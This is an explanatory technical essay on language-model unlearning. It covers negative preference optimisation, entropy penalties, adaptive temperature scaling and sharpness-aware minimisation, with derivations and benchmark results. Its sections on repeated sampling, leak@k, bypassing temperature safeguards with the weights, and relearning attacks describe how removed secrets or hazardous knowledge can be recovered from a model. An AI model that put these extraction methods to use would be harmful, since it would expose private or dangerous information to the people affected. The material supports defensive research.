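# Entropy penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation in language-model unlearning

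## Unlearning, negative preference optimisation and random sampling

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen information from a model while keeping its other abilities. The information might be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The forget set contains examples of what the model should forget, and the retain set contains examples on which it should still perform well. A common method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to a frozen copy of the original model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a more stable replacement for earlier methods that tended to wreck the model.

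Researchers have since added an entropy penalty and sharpness-aware minimisation to negative preference optimisation (NPO). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) introduced the entropy penalty, which makes answers to forget-set questions less varied, so that random sampling should turn up fewer leaks. Sharpness-aware minimisation changes the training step and is meant to stop later training from restoring the removed information. To judge either addition, a reader needs to know how NPO changes a model's probabilities and how people sample answers from them.

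### Why developers do not simply retrain

The clean way to remove training data is to retrain the model without it, but this is prohibitively expensive for a large model. One retraining would also not be enough, because removal requests under European data protection law arrive one after another, each with its own deadline, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE*. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it is hard to find every passage about a given person in such a large training corpus, so a developer may not know what to leave out.

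The motive for unlearning hazardous knowledge is different. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but adversarial prompts can get round these refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge would be safer even after such an attack, because it would have little to reveal.

Retraining is still the standard for judging unlearning. Ideal unlearning would produce a model that behaves just like a retrained model, meaning one trained without the forget set. Researchers can make this comparison on a small scale. They take a pretrained model that has never seen the relevant data, fine-tune one copy on both the forget and retain sets, and fine-tune another on the retain set alone. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and compare it with the second, which serves as the retrained model.

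### The objective and NPO's loss

Most methods share one training objective, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as a sum of two averages:

minimise (average forget loss on the forget set) + λ × (average retain loss on the retain set)

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. The probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x is π_θ(y|x). The retain loss is usually −log π_θ(y|x), the ordinary training loss, which falls as the right answer becomes more likely. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

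The simplest choice is to reverse the sign and minimise log π_θ(y|x). This is called gradient ascent because it climbs the ordinary loss instead of descending it. Because log π_θ has no lower bound, training pushes an answer's probability down just as strongly after the answer has become a million times less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent alone soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

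NPO puts a floor under the loss. Its starting point is direct preference optimisation, a method for training on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For each answer, let r be the ratio π_θ/π_ref, where π_ref is the probability under the frozen original model. With r_w for the preferred answer and r_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

−(1/β) log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

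and β is a positive constant. A forget set contains rejected answers only, so Zhang and colleagues drop the r_w term. What remains is −log σ(−β log r), which equals log(1 + r^β). Scaled by 2/β, this is the NPO loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)

At the start of unlearning r is 1 and the loss is (2/β) log 2. As the answer's probability falls towards zero, the loss falls towards zero and no further. Differentiating gives

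∇L_NPO = [2r^β/(1 + r^β)] × ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The last factor is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. NPO is therefore gradient ascent scaled by the term in square brackets, which equals 1 when r = 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, slowing the ascent.

| Probability ratio r | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
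| 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

In the row for r = 0.01, the secret answer keeps a hundredth of its old probability. The push against it has dropped to about 18% of its original strength at β = 0.5, and to about 77% at β = 0.1. Published tests have used both values of β. The retain loss does not weaken in this way, so training can plausibly settle where the weakened push against the secret balances the pull of the retain set, while the secret answer still has some probability.

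NPO is designed to move the weights away from their starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that this distance grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Smaller values of β weaken this effect, and as β → 0 NPO becomes gradient ascent. The slower movement makes NPO more stable, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which later compared the two methods' gradients, found gradient ascent stronger at removing the targeted data.

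Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of r, the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning. Early in training every r is near 1, so NPO's weights barely slow unlearning when the model is changing fastest. Worse, r doesn't reflect the starting probability. A hundredfold fall takes one answer from 90% to 0.9% and another from 0.1% to 0.001%. NPO gives both the same weight, although the first still has far more probability left to remove.

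The value of r also describes the whole answer, rather than individual tokens (the words or word pieces that a model produces one at a time). In a 20-token answer, r = 0.01 could mean that a single decisive token has fallen to 1% of its old probability, or that each token has kept about 79% of its old probability. In the second case, the model may well still give the answer, but the NPO loss is the same in both cases.

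### Benchmarks, scores and the results of 2024

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), is one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature. It contains 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of knowledge about them. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and remember the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

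MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles published after August 2023. It covers six criteria, including whether the model repeats passages word for word, can answer questions about their content, and remains generally useful.

WMDP, from Li and colleagues, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics closely related to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. Lower accuracy counts as more forgetting, down to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. WMDP remains in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

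WMDP can be scored by counting correct choices, but free-written answers need a score for leakage, the appearance of forget-set information in the answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the true answer. This works tolerably when the true answer is a few keywords, as in the MUSE questions, but badly when it is a sentence. One TOFU answer states that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence but names fantasy as the genre matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, although it has revealed nothing.

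The entailment score avoids that mistake. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the answer with the truth and returns 1 if the answer implies it and 0 if not, so the fantasy answer gets 0. Yuan and colleagues introduced the score to unlearning tests for this reason, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, prefer it for TOFU. However, because the score can only be 0 or 1, it can't measure partial leaks.

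Either leakage score should be compared with that of a model retrained without the forget set, rather than with zero. Yuan and colleagues measured an average ROUGE-L of 0.41 for a TOFU model that had never seen the forget set. The model reused phrasing from the answers about TOFU's other authors but made up the facts, and GPT-4o judged its answers to 74% of the questions to be hallucinations. On the MUSE news questions, Lee and colleagues' retrained model scored 33 out of 100, compared with 64 for the model before unlearning.

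NPO looked like a clear advance by these measures in 2024. For each question, TOFU's main test compares the probabilities of wrong answers with that of a reworded right answer, then checks whether the pattern differs from the retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning no detectable difference, as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only variants of NPO reached this threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to reach it while keeping most of the model's usefulness. After tuning the weight on the retain loss, Zhang and colleagues passed the threshold even when forgetting 90% of the data.

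NPO did much worse on MUSE. Without a retain loss, it cut the score on forget-set news questions to 0, but the retain-set score also fell to 0. Adding an ordinary retain loss brought the retain score back up to 40.5, compared with 55.2 before unlearning, but the forget-set score was then 54.6, well above the retrained model's 33.1. On the books, NPO with the same retain loss removed the forget-set answers but reduced the retain score from 66.9 to 22.8.

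### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

Few of these results show what happens when a user asks the same question many times. TOFU's statistical test compares probabilities, not sampled answers. Its ROUGE-L scores use only answers generated by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Maini and colleagues warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the greedy answer can become wrong while the secret remains as probable as before.

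Suppose someone asks an unlearned model where a fictitious author was born, and the next token has four candidates: Lisbon at 50%, Madrid at 30%, Rome at 15% and Kuwait, the true answer, at 5%. Greedy decoding always gives Lisbon. Deployed systems usually sample instead, drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Two settings control the draw.

Temperature (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-p (p) keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, discards the rest and rescales. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) devised it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because text sampled from GPT-2's full distribution drifted into nonsense. Tens of thousands of unsuitable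 tokens each had a tiny probability, but their combined probability was high enough that sampling soon picked one.

| Setting | Lisbon | Madrid | Rome | Kuwait (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, p = 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| T = 0.2, p = 1 | 92.6% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| T = 1, p = 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| T = 2, p = 1 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |

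At T = 1 and p = 1, the model samples from its unaltered distribution, so a leak reflects the model's own probabilities. At p = 0.2, the absence of leaks may only reflect the cut-off, because if the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, it is the only one that can be sampled, whatever the temperature. Low temperature hides secrets less reliably. It almost eliminates a secret that is much less likely than the leading token, as in this example, but if the leading token had 45% and the secret 40%, the secret would still appear in more than a third of draws at T = 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their main tests with T and p at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. High sampling randomness means that both settings are at or near 1.0.

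Real answers run to many tokens, all of which must be correct for the secret to leak, but the rest often follow once the first is correct. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an unlearned model on a MUSE question about the price of a driving test, £45.50, which it was supposed to have forgotten. After the pound sign, the digit 4 had a probability of about 0.18. Once it had appeared, later tokens became much more likely, and the final digit had a probability of 0.86. These figures are averages over just two leaking answers, so they only illustrate the mechanism, but it is plausible. Unlearning may have made the start of the secret less likely without making the later tokens less likely once the start has appeared.

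### Counting leaks over many answers

How much does a rare leak matter? Scholten and colleagues argue that where the secret is a password or a social security number, a leak in a small fraction of answers can be as bad as leaks everywhere. Anyone who can ask once can usually ask again. If each answer leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in k answers is

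1 − (1 − q)^k

At q = 2% this comes to 15% over 8 answers, 48% over 32 and about 92% over 128.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned the idea into a metric, leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k sampled answers to one question:

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

Each S is one answer's leakage score, between 0 and 1, on the tester's chosen metric. With a yes-or-no score such as entailment, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks, so the formula above applies. The estimate uses n = 200 sampled answers to each question. If c of them leak, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This estimate varies less than drawing k answers once and taking the highest score.

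Benchmark figures average leak@k over all the questions, and this average depends on more than leak@1, the ordinary leak rate. With 100 questions and an overall leak rate of 2%, leak@128 is about 92% if every question leaks in 2% of its answers, but only 2% if two questions always leak and the other 98 never do. A method can therefore change leak@128 a great deal without changing the average leak rate, by changing how the leaks are spread over the questions.

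Leak@k is also a pessimistic measure. The scorer uses the correct answer to pick the most revealing response, whereas a real questioner with 128 responses, many of them different and most of them wrong, would have to work out which one to believe. The measure also counts lucky guesses. If a retrained model's answers about an author's genre are random guesses, one will eventually be correct, so its leak@k rises with k too. Only leakage above the retrained model's curve should be attributed to failed unlearning.

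## How the entropy penalty is meant to stop leaks

NPO lowers the probability of the true answer but does not control where that probability goes. Scholten and colleagues add a loss term meant to concentrate the model's probability so heavily that almost every sampled answer matches the greedy one. (Other researchers do the reverse and raise the entropy of forgotten material, as Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, propose.)

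### The objective

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If token i has probability p_i, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and log n when n tokens are equally likely. In the earlier birthplace example, with Lisbon at 50%, Madrid at 30%, Rome at 15% and Kuwait at 5%, the entropy is 1.14. If Lisbon rose to 97% and the others fell to 1% each, the entropy would drop to 0.17, and the true answer, Kuwait, would appear a fifth as often.

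Scholten and colleagues turn this into a loss by averaging the entropy over the m tokens of an answer y to question x:

ℓ_ENT(x, y) = (1/m) × Σ_t H(next-token distribution given x and y_1, …, y_(t−1))

They then add it to an existing unlearning loss, which in their experiments is NPO:

L = L_NPO + λ_f × (average ℓ_ENT on the forget set) + λ_r × (average ℓ_ENT on the retain set)

The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers entropy on the forget set. The weight λ_r is negative and small, so training slightly raises entropy on the retain set. The retain term is included because the model uses the same parameters to answer both kinds of question, so training it to be certain about forgotten authors could easily make it repetitive about everything else.

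λ_r has to stay small for a reason that follows from the definition of entropy. Suppose the right answer to a retain question has a probability of 90%. The distribution can only become more even if the right answer loses probability, so a strongly negative λ_r would work against the retain loss. Scholten and colleagues tried values from 0 to −0.5, with λ_f at 1.

The name NPO+ENT comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose version differs from the original. Its loss is L_NPO + L_CE + λ × ℓ_ENT, where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and λ is 1. They write all three terms for the same question and answer, but L_CE presumably applies to the retain set. It does in their account of other methods, and cross-entropy on a forget-set answer would teach the model that answer again. Their formula has no entropy term for the retain set.

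Reisizadeh and colleagues also object to the idea itself. In their view, good unlearning should keep a model's answers varied while ensuring that sensitive tokens never appear, whereas the entropy penalty acts on token probabilities without regard to meaning. The second point follows from the formula for H, since swapping the probabilities of Lisbon and Kuwait leaves the entropy unchanged. Whether the penalty suppresses or promotes a secret therefore depends on how likely the secret already is.

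### Which tokens gain and which lose

A language model gives each possible next token a score z_i, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with p_i = e^(z_i)/Σ e^(z_j). Raising one token's logit raises its probability and lowers the probability of every other token. The derivative of p_j with respect to z_i is p_j(1 − p_i) when i and j are the same token, and −p_j p_i otherwise.

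To find how entropy responds to a logit, differentiate each term of H, which gives a factor of −(log p_j + 1), and multiply by the derivative above. Summing over j,

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i(log p_i + 1) + p_i × Σ p_j(log p_j + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p_j log p_j is −H. What remains is

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i(log p_i + H)

*STARE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives the same result and writes it as p_i(s_i − H), where s_i = −log p_i is the token's surprisal. Surprisal is high for unlikely tokens, and H is its average over the distribution. Training descends the gradient, so the penalty raises the logits of tokens that are less surprising than average and lowers the rest. The dividing line is

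p_i = e^(−H)

When n tokens are equally likely, this threshold is 1/n. More generally, e^H is roughly the number of serious candidates, so the penalty favours tokens with more than an even share of the probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), on supervised fine-tuning, reaches the same threshold another way. Slightly raising one token's probability, and scaling down the others in proportion, lowers the entropy only if that token was already above e^(−H).

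The worked cases and conditions below are deductions from the established formula. Scholten and colleagues did not report them as findings.

The penalty was designed for positions like one where a wrong answer has a probability of 0.60, the secret has 0.20 and four other tokens have 0.05 each. The entropy is 1.23 and the threshold is about 0.29, so only the wrong answer's probability exceeds it. A gradient step of size η raises the wrong answer's logit by 0.43η, and lowers the secret's by 0.08η and each of the others' by 0.09η.

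Now suppose the wrong answer has probability 0.45, the secret 0.40 and three other tokens 0.05 each. The threshold is about 0.31. The secret is above it, so the penalty at first raises the secret's logit by 0.10η and the wrong answer's by 0.17η.

A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because the other logits change too. A token's probability grows only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the changes. In the second case that average is also 0.10η, so the secret's probability barely changes, and nearly all of the wrong answer's gain comes from the three minor tokens. If the two probabilities are closer, with the wrong answer at 0.43 and the secret at 0.42, the secret's probability rises as well. The table gives the initial changes in probability, in percentage points, for a step of size 0.1.

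| Wrong answer / secret / others | Threshold | Wrong answer | Secret | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.20 / four at 0.05 | 0.29 | +1.23 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| 0.45 / 0.40 / three at 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.29 | −0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.43 / 0.42 / three at 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.12 | −0.10 |

With only two candidate tokens, the less likely one is always below the threshold. But real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and a long tail of unlikely ones raises the entropy, which lowers the threshold. If the wrong answer had a probability of 0.20, the secret 0.15 and 65 other tokens 0.01 each, the threshold would be below 0.03, and the penalty would at first make the secret more likely.

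In the third row of the table, if the small steps continue, the secret's probability climbs from 42% to a little over 43% and then starts to fall, because the wrong answer's logit always rises faster. A secret in second place therefore gains only briefly under this idealised process, though it may still survive if the wrong answer's lead is narrow and training stops early.

These calculations assume the logits at each position can change independently. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) make the same simplification in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, where they use this derivative to study entropy in reinforcement learning. Real training changes weights that all positions share, so a step that reduces entropy at one position can also affect others. The calculations show the direction in which the penalty itself pushes the logits, but they are a poor guide to how much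 a real model will change.

### The likeliest answer must already be harmless

Unless all the tokens are equally likely, the penalty increases the probability of the most likely token, and repeated steps make that token nearly certain. H is an average of surprisals, so it can't be smaller than the lowest of them, and the most likely token is therefore never below the threshold. Its logit also rises faster than any other.

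The main condition for success is that NPO first makes a harmless answer the most likely one. If the labels in the third row of the table were swapped, so that the secret had probability 0.43 and the wrong answer 0.42, that one-point difference would lead the penalty to make the model give the secret nearly every time instead of removing the leak.

NPO helps with this. When a training step makes one answer less likely, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely of the other answers, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. In the 0.45/0.40 case, a small NPO step moves about 95% of the probability the secret loses to the leading wrong answer. NPO can therefore put that wrong answer ahead when the two are nearly tied, and the penalty then widens the gap.

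But the answer that gains probability may not be harmless. If NPO suppresses "Historical Fiction" as an author's genre, the next most likely answer might be "historical novels". Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly criticise unlearning in general because training against a fixed forget set can suppress particular wordings while the model still produces paraphrases. Adding an entropy penalty could concentrate probability on a paraphrase of the secret.

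The two losses also conflict at the start of training. The model has just learned the forget-set answers, so the true token is usually the likeliest one, and the penalty pushes it up while NPO pushes it down. At a position where the true token has probability p, a step of size η changes its logit by

−w(1 − p)η from NPO, and +(λ_f/m) × p(log p + H)η from the penalty

Here w is NPO's weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start of training. The penalty is divided by m because it is an average over the tokens, whereas NPO uses the log-probability of the answer, which is a sum over them.

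| Situation, with λ_f = 1 | NPO | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training, true token at 0.90, one-token answer | −0.10 | +0.26 |
| Start of training, true token at 0.90, 20-token answer | −0.10 | +0.013 |
| r = 0.01 and β = 0.5, true token at 0.98, 20-token answer | −0.0036 | +0.0045 |

The figures are multiples of η, with the remaining probability split equally between two other tokens. For a one-token answer, such as a bare name, the penalty is stronger than NPO from the start, so training would reinforce the secret. For a full sentence like those in TOFU, NPO is nearly eight times as strong as the penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to stop NPO from displacing the secret.

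The third row shows a problem that can appear later. NPO weakens as the answer's overall probability falls, but λ_f is fixed. If a token still has a probability of 98% when the whole answer has become a hundred times less likely, the penalty can push that token's probability up more strongly than NPO pushes it down. At β = 0.1, NPO's weight would be 0.77 and its push would still be about three times as strong as the penalty's. So the same λ_f can be safe with one value of β and counterproductive with another.

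Scholten and colleagues propose an objective with fixed weights, so the NPO loss and the entropy penalty both act from the start of training. A natural fix would be to train with NPO alone until a harmless answer is the most probable one, and only then add the penalty.

### The penalty follows the true answer

Tokens with 98% probability are quite likely to remain in the middle of a secret because of how the loss measures entropy. At each position, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token prediction given the question and the preceding tokens of the true answer, rather than tokens the model generated itself.

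This may make little difference for the first decisive token. An answer about a birthplace might start with "The author was born in" whether the place that follows is right or wrong. In that case, the penalty acts on the same distribution from which the model would sample the next token.

After that token, the two paths separate. Reisizadeh and colleagues looked at an unlearned model's token probabilities on a question about a driving test that costs £45.50. Once the model had produced "£4", the next correct digit, 5, had a probability of about 0.64. Since that is more than half, 5 was the most likely token, and an entropy penalty at that position would make it even more likely. The penalty would therefore train the model to finish the secret confidently whenever it starts it.

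This could raise the leak rate even if the start of the secret became no more common. Suppose the first token of a secret appears in 5% of answers and the model then completes the secret half the time, for a leak rate of 2.5%. If the penalty raised the completion rate to 90%, the leak rate would rise to 4.5%. The penalty would need to cut the first token's probability almost in half to bring the leak rate back to 2.5%.

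Sampled answers can also take paths that the penalty never measures. A model might begin with "Born in", "She grew up in" or a refusal, while the forget set contains only "The author was born in". Lowering entropy after one opening could well lower it after the others, because the weights are shared, but the loss does not require this. All three inventors of the penalty later changed their approach to this problem in work with one further colleague. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) trains on answers sampled from the model and does not use the true answers.

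Averaging entropy over tokens creates another problem, because most of a sentence-length answer is not secret. Suppose a 20-token answer has an entropy of 1.18 at the one decisive token, as in the 0.45/0.40 case, and 0.3 at each of the other 19. The average is 0.34. Training could reduce it to 0.15 by making only the 19 ordinary tokens more predictable, which would greatly improve the loss but leave the secret with a probability of 0.40. A low average entropy on the forget set is therefore weak evidence that the leak has gone, and testing for the leak requires checking the decisive tokens or sampled answers.

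### Removing the tail with temperature

Even when the penalty works as intended, the secret keeps some probability. For leak@128 on one question to be at most 5%, each answer must have at most about a 0.04% chance of leaking the secret. The penalty's effect weakens as the secret's probability approaches such levels. If only the wrong answer and the secret remain possible, a step of a given size reduces the secret's probability by a proportion about 14 times smaller at 0.04% than at 1%.

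Scholten and colleagues add a second device, adaptive temperature scaling, that can remove what is left. It changes how answers come out of the model and leaves the weights alone. Its measure of confidence is the average, over the m tokens of an answer, of the probability of the most likely token at each position:

c(x) = (1/m) × Σ_t max_i p_i at position t

If c(x) is above a threshold, the temperature becomes 0 and the model decodes greedily. Otherwise it samples normally. The threshold is 0.9 in all the experiments because the models' average confidence stayed well below that during training. Ordinary answers should therefore rarely trigger greedy decoding and should remain varied. Setting a low temperature for every question would also suppress leaks, but it would make all answers less varied.

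The confidence threshold can separate forget-set questions from the rest only if the entropy penalty has made the model unusually confident about them. Switching to temperature 0 can then eliminate a leak that the penalty missed. For example, the leading token in a 20-token answer might have a probability of 0.97 at 19 positions, while at the decisive position a wrong answer has 0.50 and the secret 0.40. The average confidence is about 0.95, high enough to trigger the switch, so the secret's chance of appearing falls from 40% to zero.

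The timing of the confidence measurement matters because a switch to greedy decoding partway through an answer could come too late. The formula averages over a whole answer, so a system could generate one, compute c(x) and, if it is above 0.9, discard the answer and decode again greedily. If the system instead kept a running average and switched partway through, it might already have sampled the first digit of the £45.50, and greedy decoding would probably complete the price.

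Adaptive temperature scaling also protects a system only if its operator controls the decoding, because anyone with a copy of the weights can skip it and sample at T = 1. It could be effective for a hosted model, but it has the same weakness as the penalty. If the secret is still the most likely answer, decoding at temperature 0 always returns it.

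## How sharpness-aware minimisation is meant to make forgetting last

Someone with a copy of an unlearned model's weights can train the model further as well as change its temperature. Training on a few dozen forget-set examples may bring back most of what the model had lost. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is meant to hinder this relearning by making the forgetting survive small changes to the weights.

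### A method for better generalisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) originally developed SAM to make image classifiers more accurate on new images, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and two fits with the same training loss can differ greatly in accuracy on new data. Earlier research had linked this difference to the shape of the loss around the final weights. A small change in the weights raises the loss steeply at a sharp minimum but hardly changes it at a flat one.

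The case for SAM rests on a bound. For any radius ρ > 0, with high probability over the choice of training data,

loss on new data ≤ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

Here L is the training loss, w the weights, ε a change in the weights, ‖ε‖ its length and h an increasing function. The first term on the right is the highest training loss within distance ρ of w. A larger ρ raises this term and lowers the second. Foret and colleagues minimise the first term and replace h with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, because the form of h depends heavily on details of the proof. The bound therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

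On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also helped when some training labels were wrong, which suggested that it makes networks less prone to memorising noise.

### An adversary who shifts the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, brought SAM to language-model unlearning. (Three of them had also written *Simplicity Prevails*.) They describe relearning as an adversary's search for a shift δ that, when added to the unlearned weights θ, brings the information back. They assume that the adversary's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed, so the adversary tries to make the forget loss as high as possible. The developer wants it to be low even after the worst shift:

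min_θ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ ℓ_r(θ) ]

Here ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the forget and retain losses, and λ is the same weight as before. The adversary's weight changes apply only to the forget loss. *SAUL* (2026), a later method, also protects the retain loss against weight changes.

Real relearning differs from this game in that the attacker may have only a small part of the forget set, will probably use the ordinary training loss, and can take as many steps as they like.

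The limit ρ is the hardest assumption to defend. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.01 after finding that 0.001 helped little and 0.1 did damage. This is the length of the shift across all the weights of a model with about 7 billion weights, or roughly 0.0000001 per weight. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves each weight by about the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which Fan and colleagues used for NPO on MUSE, that step would have a length of about 0.8, or 80 times ρ.

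By this rough calculation, real fine-tuning leaves the protected region almost immediately. If SAM makes relearning harder, it must change the loss over a wider region than the objective covers. This is plausible because a surface that is flat nearby may well stay fairly flat further out, but the objective doesn't require it.

### Finding the worst shift

Nobody can search billions of dimensions for the exact worst shift, so SAM treats the loss near θ as a straight slope. Writing ℓ for the forget loss,

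ℓ(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + δ·∇ℓ(θ)

The first term does not depend on δ. The second is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the greatest length allowed, so

δ = ρ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖

The gradient of the NPO loss is ∇log π_θ(y|x) multiplied by a positive weight. For a single example, this weight cancels when SAM rescales the gradient to length ρ, so the adversary's move is a small step in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the forgotten answer. One step of plain gradient descent on that answer would move the parameters in the same direction.

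Putting δ back into the approximation gives

ℓ_SAM(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

SAM thus adds a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. The link to curvature appears when training differentiates this penalty. Let v = ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖ be the direction of the gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The derivative of ‖∇ℓ‖ is Hv, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in direction v. So

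∇ℓ_SAM ≈ ∇ℓ + ρHv

Fan and colleagues conclude that solving this problem reduces the curvature. This doesn't quite follow, because training can stop wherever the forget and retain terms cancel, which doesn't require Hv to be zero.

A one-dimensional example shows why sharpness-aware minimisation still tends towards flat minima. Suppose two minima have the same loss, but one has curvature 100 and the other has curvature 1, so moving a distance x from the minimum raises the loss by 50x² in the first case and 0.5x² in the second. A shift of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and by 0.005 at the flat one. The table shows one training step from x = 0.01, with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

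| | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient after the shift, at x = 0.11 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Position after an ordinary step | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Position after a SAM step | −0.10 | 0.0089 |

An ordinary step lands exactly on the sharp minimum and training stops there. The SAM step overshoots to −0.10, and later steps jump back and forth between 0.10 and −0.10, where the loss is 0.5. At the flat minimum, SAM ends up within about 0.0005 of the bottom. In a model with many weights, the jumping can move training out of the sharp valley and into a flatter one.

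The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes plain NPO as ending in a sharp minimum of this kind, where small weight changes can undo the forgetting. This description is only approximate, because NPO's forget loss has no minimum of its own. Any minimum comes from its balance with the retain loss.

Flatness may also be only part of the reason some forgetting lasts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which relearning easily restores, and that changes to minor components last longer. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* compares image classifiers trained with SAM with "grokked" ones, which start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. It concludes that flatness alone can't explain why the grokked models unlearn better. Flatness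 may still help, but a flatter loss surface is weak evidence of lasting forgetting unless someone also tests whether the information can be relearned.

### The training step

Strictly, the gradient of the SAM loss should include the way δ itself changes as θ changes. Foret and colleagues dropped this second-order part to save computation, and found to their surprise that including it made the results worse in an initial experiment. Fan and colleagues drop it too. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

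1. Draw an example from the forget set and compute the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights θ.
2. Rescale this gradient to length ρ, which gives δ.
3. Move temporarily to θ + δ and compute the gradient of the forget loss again. Call the result g_f.
4. Return to θ, draw an example from the retain set and compute the gradient of the retain loss, g_r.
5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η(g_f + λg_r), where η is the learning rate.

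The algorithm temporarily shifts the weights by δ to measure g_f, then applies g_f to the original weights. It does not need to compute the Hessian H, because the gradient at θ + δ is already approximately ∇ℓ + ρHv.

SAM adds one gradient computation to each training step. Ordinary training therefore needs two per step instead of one. NPO with a retain loss already needs two, so NPO+SAM needs three, or about 50% more computation if the batches are the same size.

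Measuring the gradient at θ + δ also partly reverses the weakening of NPO as unlearning proceeds. The forgotten answer is more likely at θ + δ, so the ratio r and NPO's weight are both higher. If the shift raised r from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight would rise from 0.18 to 0.48 at β = 0.5, but only from 0.77 to 0.89 at β = 0.1. Fan and colleagues used β = 0.1 on MUSE and values from 0.01 to 0.05 on WMDP, so this effect was probably small in their experiments.

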